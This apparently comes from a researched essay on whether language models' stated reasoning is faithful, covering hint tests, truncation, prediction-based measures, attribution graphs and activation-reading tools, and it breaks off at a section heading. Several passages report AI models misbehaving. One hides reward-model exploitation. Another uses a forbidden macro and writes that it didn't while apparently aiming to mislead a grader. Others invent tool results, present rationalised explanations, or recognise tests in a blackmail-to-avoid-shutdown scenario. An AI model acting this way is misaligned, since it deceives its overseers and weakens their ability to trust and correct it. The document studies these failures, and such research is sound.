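In the hint tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out the hint in about 75% of cases, while the paired questions gave a rate of 0.04%. The first figure is a percentage of only the answers that a hint changed, while the second is a percentage of all pairs, including the great majority in which nothing much seems to have swayed the model.

Omissions in Young's data can be counted as a share of the answers that moved or as a share of all runs. Answers moved to the hinted option in about 34% of the runs with written hints, and in about 30% of those, the chain of thought didn't give the hint as a reason. So the answer moved without the hint being given as a reason in about 10% of all the runs with written hints, even though every question in them came with a misleading hint.

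The paired test also misses hidden influences that push a model towards the right answer or change its answers only 20% of the time. It therefore can't show that the other 99.96% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pairs had faithful reasoning.

Hint tests give different results even for the same model. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 39% of the time in Anthropic's test and 59% in Chua and Evans's. In Young's test, the rate was either 74.8% or 94.8%, depending on who judged the same chains of thought. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, which may have made the model more likely to mention them.

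In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) examines how the choice of judge affects measured faithfulness. On the same 10,276 cases, a search for set phrases gave an average rate of 74.4%. The rate rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models also checked the cases the search had missed, while Claude Sonnet 4 on its own gave 69.7%. The ranking of the models also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the panel and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4.

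The judges disagreed most about the Stanford professor hint, with rates of 97.3% and 53.9%. A chain of thought might note that the professor favours C, and then argue for C on other grounds as if the professor's opinion had made no difference. The phrase search counts that as a mention, but Claude Sonnet 4 was judging whether the hint was given as a reason. Even a passing mention of the comment "purge old entries" would help the hospital's administrator, because she could reword the comment and run the predictor again. But if the predictor's explanation mentioned the comment and then gave only the untested backup as a reason, it still wouldn't be faithful.

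### Cutting or altering the reasoning

A chain of thought might mention every influence and still have no effect on the answer. Researchers test for this by changing the chain of thought while keeping the question the same. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's chain of thought short after each sentence and asked for its answer. If the answer after one sentence matches the answer after the full chain, the remaining sentences probably didn't determine it.

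The table shows some of their results. The last column is an average over the places to cut, where 0 means cutting never changed the answer and 1 means it always did.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers changed by cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 |
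| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

The model could answer nearly all the easy science questions without writing out any reasoning, so the reasoning it wrote for them was mostly unnecessary. On algebra, it depended heavily on its written reasoning. More surprisingly, on the logic problems the reasoning often changed the model's answers without making them noticeably more accurate.

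Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into a model's written reasoning, which clearly affected its answer to one algebra problem. In the problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning and let it continue. It calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%.

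Replacing the whole chain of thought with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy over writing nothing, so in this model the benefit of a chain of thought didn't come just from extra computation. Barez and colleagues note that in later experiments, meaningless filler did help some models, particularly specially trained ones.

Larger models tended to depend less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight sets of questions, writing out the reasoning changed the answer less often for a model with 175 billion parameters than for one with 13 billion. In tests with sums, the text also mattered less for larger models and easier sums. A low score may only mean that the model didn't need the text, since a model that can already answer correctly will give the same answer whatever happens to its text. The title of a follow-up paper, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, suggests this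 interpretation.

These tests have the same weakness as erasing words from the input. If a model can find the square root of 144 in several ways, deleting the line "144 = 12 × 12" won't change its answer, even if it normally uses that line. The opposite error may occur if an edited chain of thought looks so unlike anything the model would write that the strangeness of the text changes the answer. Cutting the text short avoids that problem because the remaining text is the model's own writing.

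Counting changed answers also misses smaller effects. *LIFT* (2025) instead measures how much the logarithm of the answer's probability falls when a step and everything after it are removed. Suppose the hospital's guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 90% after its full chain of thought, but 60% when the chain is cut off just before the step about the backup. The verdict is "unsafe" both times, but the log probability falls by ln 0.9 − ln 0.6, or about 0.41.

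### Can reasons be real if they leave out the hint?

If a hint changes what a model writes, and that text then changes the answer, the stated reasons helped produce the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint tests wrongly count such reasons as unfaithful when they are only incomplete. No short text could list everything that happens in a network.

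They tested this by mixing the hint and the text in different combinations. Suppose the head of IT's opinion that a script is safe makes the guard write that the duplicates are exact copies, without mentioning the head of IT. The probabilities below are invented:

| What the guard receives | Probability of "safe" |
|---|---|
| No hint, original reasoning | 20% |
| Hint, original reasoning | 35% |
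| No hint, reasoning it wrote after seeing the hint | 50% |

Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models on three sets of questions, using the opinion of a Stanford professor as a hint. The hint had a direct effect of 15 points and an indirect effect, through the reasoning, of 30 points. The indirect effect was clearly above zero in all nine combinations of model and question set, even though the chains of thought didn't mention the professor. So the text carried some of the hint's influence, although part of that influence usually bypassed it.

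The online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes Turpin's experiment as roughly holding the chain of thought constant while the hint changes the answer. Zaman and Srivastava's result suggests that the chain of thought may have changed more than that, since it can change in ways that matter without mentioning the hint.

They also had models answer each question many times. The chance that at least one of 16 chains of thought mentioned the professor hint was close to 90% for one model, but below 50% for the other two. Even if each attempt has only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. An administrator who reads one explanation would then have only a 13% chance of seeing the hint mentioned. The language model that looked for mentions was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported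 were real, and 16 attempts give it more opportunities for false reports.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out an influence doesn't make the other reasons false, but the omitted influence can still be the most important thing to know. In the Scientist AI example, an explanation that mentioned only the backup was accurate, but the administrator couldn't learn from it that the system had reacted to the word "purge".

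### Tasks that need written steps

A model can copy an answer from a hint without working anything out. When a task is too hard for that, the model can't easily avoid writing out some of the steps. The evaluation group METR tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025).

METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematics problems the models couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. Some of the 131 clues took work to decode. In one, a note attached to a code change gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer was 4,056. METR also measured how well each model could decode each clue without writing anything. This showed which clues needed written steps.

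Of the 21,272 runs in which the model used a clue of that kind, METR found only three in which the chain of thought plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is much more generous than Anthropic's. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7. METR would accept this because the calculation is there, even though the dream is made up. Under a stricter standard that required mentioning the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even with difficult clues. The researchers had also used an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues at all, which may have made the models write about them more openly.

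METR also gave OpenAI's o3 each problem and chain of thought, without the clue, and had it judge whether the tested model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. It did almost as well on clues that needed no written steps, so even an unfaithful chain of thought usually contained useful evidence. The task may have been easier than it sounds, because the runs with clues all used problems the tested model couldn't solve, while the others used problems it sometimes could.

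How much the hospital guard's chain of thought reveals depends on the script. To find out whether a long program will eventually delete the backups, the guard may have to follow the files through many steps, and its chain of thought will probably include them. But the guard can react to the word "purge" without writing any steps. The administrator therefore can't assume that the chain of thought would reveal this fault, even if it traces the files carefully. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly conclude that a chain of thought is often more useful for spotting bad reasoning than for certifying that an answer is right.

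Models also need written steps for fewer and fewer tasks. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A future guard might follow the files through that long program without writing anything down, and its chain of thought could then omit those steps as easily as it now omits a hint.

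## Do a model's stated reasons predict its behaviour in similar cases?

Hint tests can show that a model left something out of its stated reasons, but they don't measure how much useful information those reasons contain. They also work only when a hint changes the model's answer, which happens less and less with newer models. Another approach is to check whether people who have read a model's reasons can predict what it will do in a similar case.

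Suppose the hospital's guard blocks the clean-up script and gives the untested backup as its reason. The administrator would expect it to allow the same script once a technician has successfully restored the backup. She would also expect it to block other bulk deletions that rely on an untested backup. If the guard does neither, its explanation has misled her, however sensible it sounded.

### How the test works

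A researcher collects 100 pairs of scripts. The second script in each pair is a counterfactual version of the first, with one or two details changed. An observer (a person or another language model) sees both scripts and the guard's verdict on the first, and guesses its verdict on the second. The observer guesses again after reading the guard's explanation of its first verdict. The researcher then runs the guard on the second scripts and counts the correct guesses.

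Suppose the observer gets 60 out of 100 predictions right without the explanations and 75 with them. The gain is 15 points, which means the explanations removed 15 of the original 40 errors, or 37.5%.

The guesses without explanations provide a baseline, because an observer can often do quite well by assuming that similar scripts get the same verdict. Dividing by the remaining errors adjusts for difficulty, since an observer who already gets 90 out of 100 right can gain at most 10 points.

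The 15 points are a net gain, so the explanations might, for example, have corrected 20 wrong guesses and made five right ones wrong. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) calls reasoning "actively helpful" when it lets the observer correct a wrong guess and "actively harmful" when it makes a right guess wrong.

### Early results

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to test free-text explanations in this way. In one case, GPT-4 answered that a BLT, a bacon sandwich, is hard to get in Casablanca because most Moroccans are Muslim and pork is not a common food there. A reader would infer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when the researchers asked whether it was, GPT-4 answered no.

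For each explanation, language models wrote ten related questions, and people judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied. On yes/no questions where it implied one, that answer matched the model's actual answer about 80% of the time. Reasons the model wrote before its answer predicted its answers no better overall than reasons it wrote afterwards, even though only the former could have influenced the answer. How plausible people found an explanation was almost uncorrelated (about 0.02) with how well it predicted the model's answers.

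Chen and colleagues didn't check how well people would have guessed without the explanations, so common sense may account for much of the 80%. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers with and without explanations. The explanations raised average accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which removes about 5% of the errors, but they raised average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some volunteers abandoned a correct guess because of a convincing detail that turned out to be irrelevant to the model's next answer. If the hospital's administrator responded like these volunteers, the guard's explanations would make her much more confident in her predictions of what it will do next, but hardly more accurate.

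### A larger test

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found larger gains with language models as observers. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on questions from seven datasets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employee resignations, income, a bank's marketing campaign, and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. They used 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset, and each question had two possible answers.

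In six of the datasets, both questions in a pair came from existing records that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain. Methods that edit one feature at a time can produce impossible cases. One such method turned a breast cancer patient in her sixties into a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

Five language models acted as observers. The researchers averaged their accuracy with explanations (A₁) and without them (A₀), and calculated what they call the normalized simulatability gain:

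NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

For the hospital's scripts, this is (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375, the same 37.5% as before. A score of 100% means the observers predicted every answer correctly when they had the explanations, and a negative score means the explanations made their guesses worse. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Gain in points | NSG |
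|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |

All 18 models scored between the first two rows of this table, so every model's explanations helped on average. Larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones, but the commercial models showed no such trend, and a small Gemma model scored highest. Newer models may score differently, since all those tested came out before mid-February 2026.

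For the Qwen models, explanations averaging 135 words helped the observers more than chains of thought averaging 722 words, perhaps because the useful parts were easier to find. This result is compatible with Young's finding that final answers rarely mention a hint, since a short explanation can give a model's main criteria and still leave out an unusual influence such as a hint.

A model can score well on this test even if its answers are bad. Qwen 3 32B had an NSG of 35.6%, although it was right about heart disease only 51.9% of the time and about the return of breast cancer only 31.8%. Likewise, if the hospital guard's explanation correctly gave the word "purge" as the reason it blocked a script, observers could predict its verdicts very well, but the verdicts would be no more trustworthy.

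### Would another model's explanation do as well?

Part of the gain came from correcting a bias in the observers, who expected models to change their answers more often than they did. When a model gave the same answer to both questions, observers wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with it. Any sensible explanation might reduce this bias, even one unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

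To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced some of the explanations with ones from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models from each family, with these results:

| Family | NSG with the model's own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
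| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better in every family. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon resign. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised how recently the employee had joined, while Claude's cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. When the researchers asked both models about a similar employee with more education and a longer time at the company, only GPT-5.2 changed its answer. All five observers predicted both answers correctly from the models' own explanations, and got both wrong from the swapped ones.

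Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can learn some things about its own workings better than an outside observer could. But explanations from other models provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders gave much the same reasons as the people who had judged the job applicant. The remaining tenth suggests that a model's explanations contain something specific to that model, but the model needn't have observed its own workings to produce it. A model that gives a lot of weight to job tenure may also tend to mention tenure when it explains any resignation, including one that another model predicted.

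The gain also depends on the observer. The two most accurate, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, gained about 5 points, while the other three gained 11 or 12. Observers who can already predict a model well have less to learn from its explanations. They might also ignore the explanations and work out the answer themselves, a problem that *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) raises.

It isn't clear how well language models stand in for people here. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but in Hong and Roth's study a language model's guesses matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time. The gains in the tables may therefore be a poor guide to what an administrator would learn.

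### Explanations that mislead every observer

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five observers guess wrong after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. The explanations may not have caused all of these errors, because the definition would also count cases where all five would have guessed wrong without them.

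In one dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and cited a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. The researchers then swapped the men and the women. The car should still have continued under that principle, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, which again killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Both models' explanations gave a principle that the model didn't follow and left out the effect of the victims' sex.

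The average NSG was only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8% on diabetes. For some models, the explanations of their moral choices made their behaviour harder to predict, with an NSG of −30.4% for Gemma 3 12B. This is worrying for guards that judge both an action's effects and whether it is acceptable.

In the income questions, models did not generally seem to hide their use of race or sex. Misleading explanations were no more common when a person's race, sex or age changed, but were more common when education changed. Mayne and colleagues think that models mostly have trouble putting into words how they use the features that matter to the task. Some explanations still left out features that affected the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, once omitted race and marital status when explaining an income prediction, then changed its answer when those features changed.

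### Verdicts that vary from run to run

The test assumes that a changed verdict reflects the changed detail. In the opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of assumption fails for language models. A model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, and even removing a comma can change its answer. Because the same reasoning can produce different outputs, a changed output is weak evidence that the reasoning changed.

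Suppose the hospital's guard blocks a certain script in 70% of runs. Even a perfect explanation wouldn't let anyone predict its verdict on that script correctly more than 70% of the time. If the guard then allowed a slightly different script, the different verdict might be due to chance.

Mayne and colleagues ran two models many times on the same questions to estimate how much random variation in the models' answers lowers the NSG. They calculated that an ideal observer who always guesses a model's most common answer would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were 35.6% and 34.9%. Random variation therefore accounts for about a third of the shortfall from 100% for Qwen and about a seventh for Gemma. The rest could come from poor explanations or from observers who failed to use them well.

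The administrator can account for random variation by running the guard 20 times on each script. If it blocks the original 14 times and the changed version 13 times, the change probably made little difference. She should also try a few edits that ought not to matter, such as moving a comma, to see how much the verdict shifts anyway.

### Is a consistent explanation a faithful one?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests which compare only inputs and outputs can't establish faithfulness. These tests measure self-consistency, or whether a model's outputs fit together. Parcalabescu and Frank consider self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because the process that produces a model's explanations may differ from the one that produces its answers.

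Suppose the guard reacts to a comment that only the hospital's night team puts in its scripts, and the night team never tests its backups, while the day team always does. The reason "nobody has tested the backup" would then predict the guard's verdict on every script in the hospital's archive. It would fail only in an unusual case, such as a night-team script with a tested backup. Existing records, like those that Mayne and colleagues used, provide realistic cases but may not include the rare combinations that separate two possible causes, so a researcher may have to create these, even if some look odd.

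In other cases, no change to the input would reveal that an explanation is false. One child may work out 6 × 7 by adding six sevens, while another remembers that it is 42. If both always get their sums right, the explanation "I added six sevens" predicts the second child's answer even though it is false.

An accurate account can also be useless for prediction. Chen and colleagues point out that a network's weights describe its computation perfectly, but people can't use them to predict what it will do. GPT-5.2 once wrote that it had chosen "arbitrarily" between two equally bad crashes. Even if that explanation was faithful, an observer would learn almost nothing from it about the model's next choice.

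Parcalabescu and Frank proposed a measure, CC-SHAP, that is meant to track the model's computation more closely. It uses SHAP to estimate how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. If "purge" strongly affected the guard's verdict but barely affected its explanation, the score would be low. Parcalabescu and Frank still call CC-SHAP a measure of self-consistency, because an explanation can depend on the same words as the answer yet misdescribe how the model used them.

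*Position* (2026) argues for training language models to be more self-consistent as a goal in its own right, and gives the faithfulness of chains of thought as one example. The administrator would prefer a guard whose explanations match its behaviour, but the match would not prove that the explanations describe how the guard works.

### Different measures, different scores

These tests often disagree, though they should roughly agree if they all measured the same property. Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight existing tests and their own measure on 11 models. For LLaMA 2-7b, on the same 100 questions, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% in a hint test to 65% in a test that inserts words into the question. GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 100% on some tests and 0% on others. It hardly ever changed its answer, which counts as faithful in a test that adds a hint but as unfaithful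 in one that inserts a mistake into the model's reasoning.

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to score better on one measure of faithfulness at a time and checked whether their other scores rose too. Four of the measures involve altering the chain of thought, for example by cutting it short or rewording it. Training on one of these four improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. The results would probably have been more uniform if all four measured the same property.

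The measures do have something in common. Sun and colleagues also measured whether a model's answer changes after it is made to forget the knowledge behind a step in its reasoning. Training on this measure improved scores on other measures in 24 of 30 comparisons on the science questions and 23 of 25 on the logic questions.

Even a single kind of test can give different results. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations lowered the volunteers' accuracy by as much as 2 points or raised it by as much as 6, depending on how the researchers produced the related questions. If a company advertised its guard's explanations as 90% faithful, the hospital would need to know which test the company had used and on what cases.

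### When is prediction enough?

Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how a model will behave on related inputs. There is a good case for this as a practical standard. The administrator needs to know what the guard will do so that she can decide which scripts to leave to it and which a person should check. She may not need a description of its calculations.

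If she already has the changed script, she can run the guard on it, which is more reliable than any prediction. Explanations are more useful for cases she can't run, such as next month's scripts, or when there are too many versions to try. They can also help her choose what to test. If the guard gives the backup as its reason, she can start by changing what the maintenance log records about the backup.

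Prediction is a sufficient standard if future scripts resemble those in the test, the guard behaves the same way outside the test, and the hospital can tolerate an occasional unexpected verdict. All three conditions may hold for a guard that sorts routine maintenance scripts on a copy of the database.

Even then, the hospital should pay attention to which predictions are wrong. The administrator loses some time if the guard blocks a script she expected it to allow, but she may lose the database if it allows a script she expected it to block. Both errors count equally in NSG. Suppose 10 of the observer's original 40 errors were of the second, dangerous kind, and that with the explanations the observer made 25 errors, 15 of them dangerous. The NSG would still be 37.5%, although the number of dangerous errors had gone up by half.

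Prediction tests are least reassuring about rare disasters. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that NSG is an average and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. Because the test covers only a sample of cases, it can easily miss a rare fault, and a fault that appeared once in 7,000 pairs would barely change the score.

It is also unclear whether these results would hold for a model with something to hide. The seven datasets gave the models no obvious reason to misrepresent how they reached their answers, and the researchers occasionally saw signs that a model had recognised the test. A guard with a hidden goal could explain thousands of ordinary verdicts accurately and still give a false explanation when it mattered. The administrator would then need to know how the guard computes its verdicts, because two computations that give the same verdict on every script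 she has tested can still give different verdicts on the one that destroys the records.

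## What do a network's internals show about its stated reasons?

In hint tests and prediction tests, researchers change a model's input and observe its output. Anyone who has the model's weights can also record the activations behind an answer, alter some of them partway through the calculation, and see whether the answer changes. Researchers have used this method to check models' accounts of how they reached their answers.

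### Tracing a computation

Reading activations one by one doesn't get far, because a single unit in a network usually takes part in representing many unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, got round this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They worked in three steps:

1. They trained a substitute network to reproduce much of the model's computation with 30 million units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often tell what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it. If these are all about Texas, the feature gets the label "Texas".
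2. For one particular prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others and the answer. They dropped the weak connections, grouped similar features, and drew the rest as an attribution graph.
3. They went back to the original model, suppressed or boosted some of the features, and checked whether the answer changed as the graph predicted.

The third step is needed because the graph describes the substitute, which might reach the same answers in a different way.

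For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in the real model and activated "California" features instead, it answered "Sacramento". The "Texas" step therefore influenced the answer, even though the model never wrote the word. The graph also contained a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed this step.

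An engineer could examine the hospital's guard in the same way and test steps, such as "this programmer is careless", that don't correspond to any word in the script.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One route estimates the sum, with features for "about 36" and "about 60" activating a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other finds the exact last digit, which is 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. If the estimate is off by less than 5, 95 is the only possible sum that ends in 5.

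When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They also traced how it produced the 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before, so the model hadn't switched to the schoolbook method. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and it learned to add through training that adjusted its weights to produce the right output.

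The researchers also tested whether the last-digit features affect answers. These features are active in many texts that aren't obviously about addition, including citations of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the year of volume 36, the model adds 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, and gets 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" features with "9 + 9" features, the prediction changed to 1998.

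The model's account of carrying the 1 is a rationalisation. The method it describes is correct and gives the right answer, so nobody could have detected the rationalisation by checking the arithmetic.

### Performed, made up or worked backwards

Lindsey and colleagues also traced three pieces of written reasoning that look much alike. In the first, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. It wrote that the square root of 64 is 8, and the graph shows that it did compute this. When the prompt suggested a different final answer, the model wavered a little but still reached the correct one.

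In the second, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't work out directly. It wrote that it was using a calculator, though it had none, and the graph contains no sign of a real calculation. The researchers concluded that it was probably guessing, but they couldn't rule out a computation that their method had missed.

The third problem asked for the same cosine multiplied by 5, and the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. In the graph, this figure comes from dividing the user's 4 by 5, the number the model was about to multiply by. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" made 0.8 less likely, and when the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's reasoning led to the new answer.

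A hint test could have caught the third case without examining the model's internals, since changing the hint changed the answer. The trace also showed that the final multiplication was correct but the model had chosen the number it multiplied to fit the hint. In these examples the researchers already had a clear guess about what they would find, so the results don't show how often tracing would expose a false account that nobody suspected.

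Tracing can also support a model's stated reasons. Given a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain in the upper abdomen, the model suggested asking about visual disturbances, and explained that the case looked like pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt didn't mention that condition, but features for it were active before the model answered. When researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem. So the reason it gave was at least part of the real reason for its suggestion.

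In another case, other researchers had trained a version of Claude to exploit supposed flaws in the automated system that scored its answers, and not to reveal this. For instance, it often added an unrequested verse about the poem it had just written. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these scoring flaws that was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. Suppressing this and related features reduced the chance of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

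### How much does a trace leave out?

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Part of the loss occurs because the substitute network doesn't fully reproduce the original, and the graph includes the difference as "error" entries that nobody can interpret. People then remove connections and group features by hand, which simplifies the graph further.

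The method also takes as given which earlier words the model drew on at each step, so it couldn't explain why the model used the person's suggested answer in the cosine problem. For the hospital's guard, a graph might show that information from the comment reached the verdict, but not why the guard drew on the comment rather than the maintenance log.

A partial trace can mislead even if everything in it is true, for example if the effect of "purge" is hidden in the error entries. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of this research.

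Each graph also covers a single prompt, and the guard might handle the next script differently. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that changing a model's internals is the best available test of an explanation, but they think this test takes too much human effort to use on models that answer billions of requests.

### Turning activations into text

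Some newer tools describe activations in ordinary English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of language models, called oracles, to answer questions about the original models' activations. The activations go into the oracle's prompt at marked positions, followed by a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" The oracle starts with the same weights as the original but runs separately from it.

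Researchers trained the oracle on three kinds of examples, about a million in total, and knew the right answer to each. In some, the oracle answered questions about instructions the original model had received, such as what tone to adopt. In others, it answered yes/no questions about a text. In the rest, it predicted the words that came just before or after the activations.

To check the oracles, Karvonen and colleagues used models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these gave hints about a secret word but never wrote it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for examining a model's internals. On models that followed secret coded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best such method scored 52%. But for one of the three kinds of secret, clever prompting worked better than the oracle.

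An oracle might pass many tests by reconstructing the text from the activations and answering from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that this makes the tools hard to evaluate. Karvonen and colleagues partly addressed the problem by training models on facts about 100 invented people and then showing them only a name. The oracles could report facts such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time for openly available models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. These facts weren't in the prompt, so the oracles must have got them from the activations. Asking the openly available models directly would have worked far better, since they answered more than 80% of such questions correctly.

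Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, don't need questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of a model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the original activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close match and adjusts the reconstructor to reproduce activations more accurately from those descriptions.

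The researchers measure the match as follows, where each error is an average squared distance from the true activations:

Share of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives 3, the share is 70%. At first, the verbalizers wrote nonsense, so the researchers began by training both copies on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This alone brought the share to between 30% and 40%. The fully trained tools reached 60% to 80%.

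### What the models hadn't said

Researchers have used these tools to find several things that models left out of their answers. In one test, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, so a user would have thought the answer came from the tool. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that figure. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was reading the question.

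In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, although the model had written nothing about one. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, office tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken. Sometimes it invented a result and didn't admit it, but the descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records".

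Bazzani and Mossing also found information that the small model couldn't report when asked. They had it guess the native languages of people who had written essays in English. It guessed more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essays. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did better still from the essays alone, so the gap between what a model represents and what it can report may depend on how capable the model is.

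The most ambitious claim is that the descriptions reveal when a model has recognised a test. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It didn't, and it never mentioned a test in writing, but one description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 points in each of many transcripts and counted a transcript if any of the 50 descriptions indicated a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. The same method counted 4% of ordinary coding sessions.

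Nobody can directly check whether the model believed it was in a test, so the researchers made the prompts more realistic, which generally lowered the rate. They also shifted the model's activations towards or away from "this is a test", which moved the rate in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld reply that the results would be the same if those activations represented something simpler, such as an artificial-looking prompt. The experiments are good evidence that something in the network tracks the difference between tests and real use, but weaker evidence that this is a belief about being tested.

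### Can the translator invent an account?

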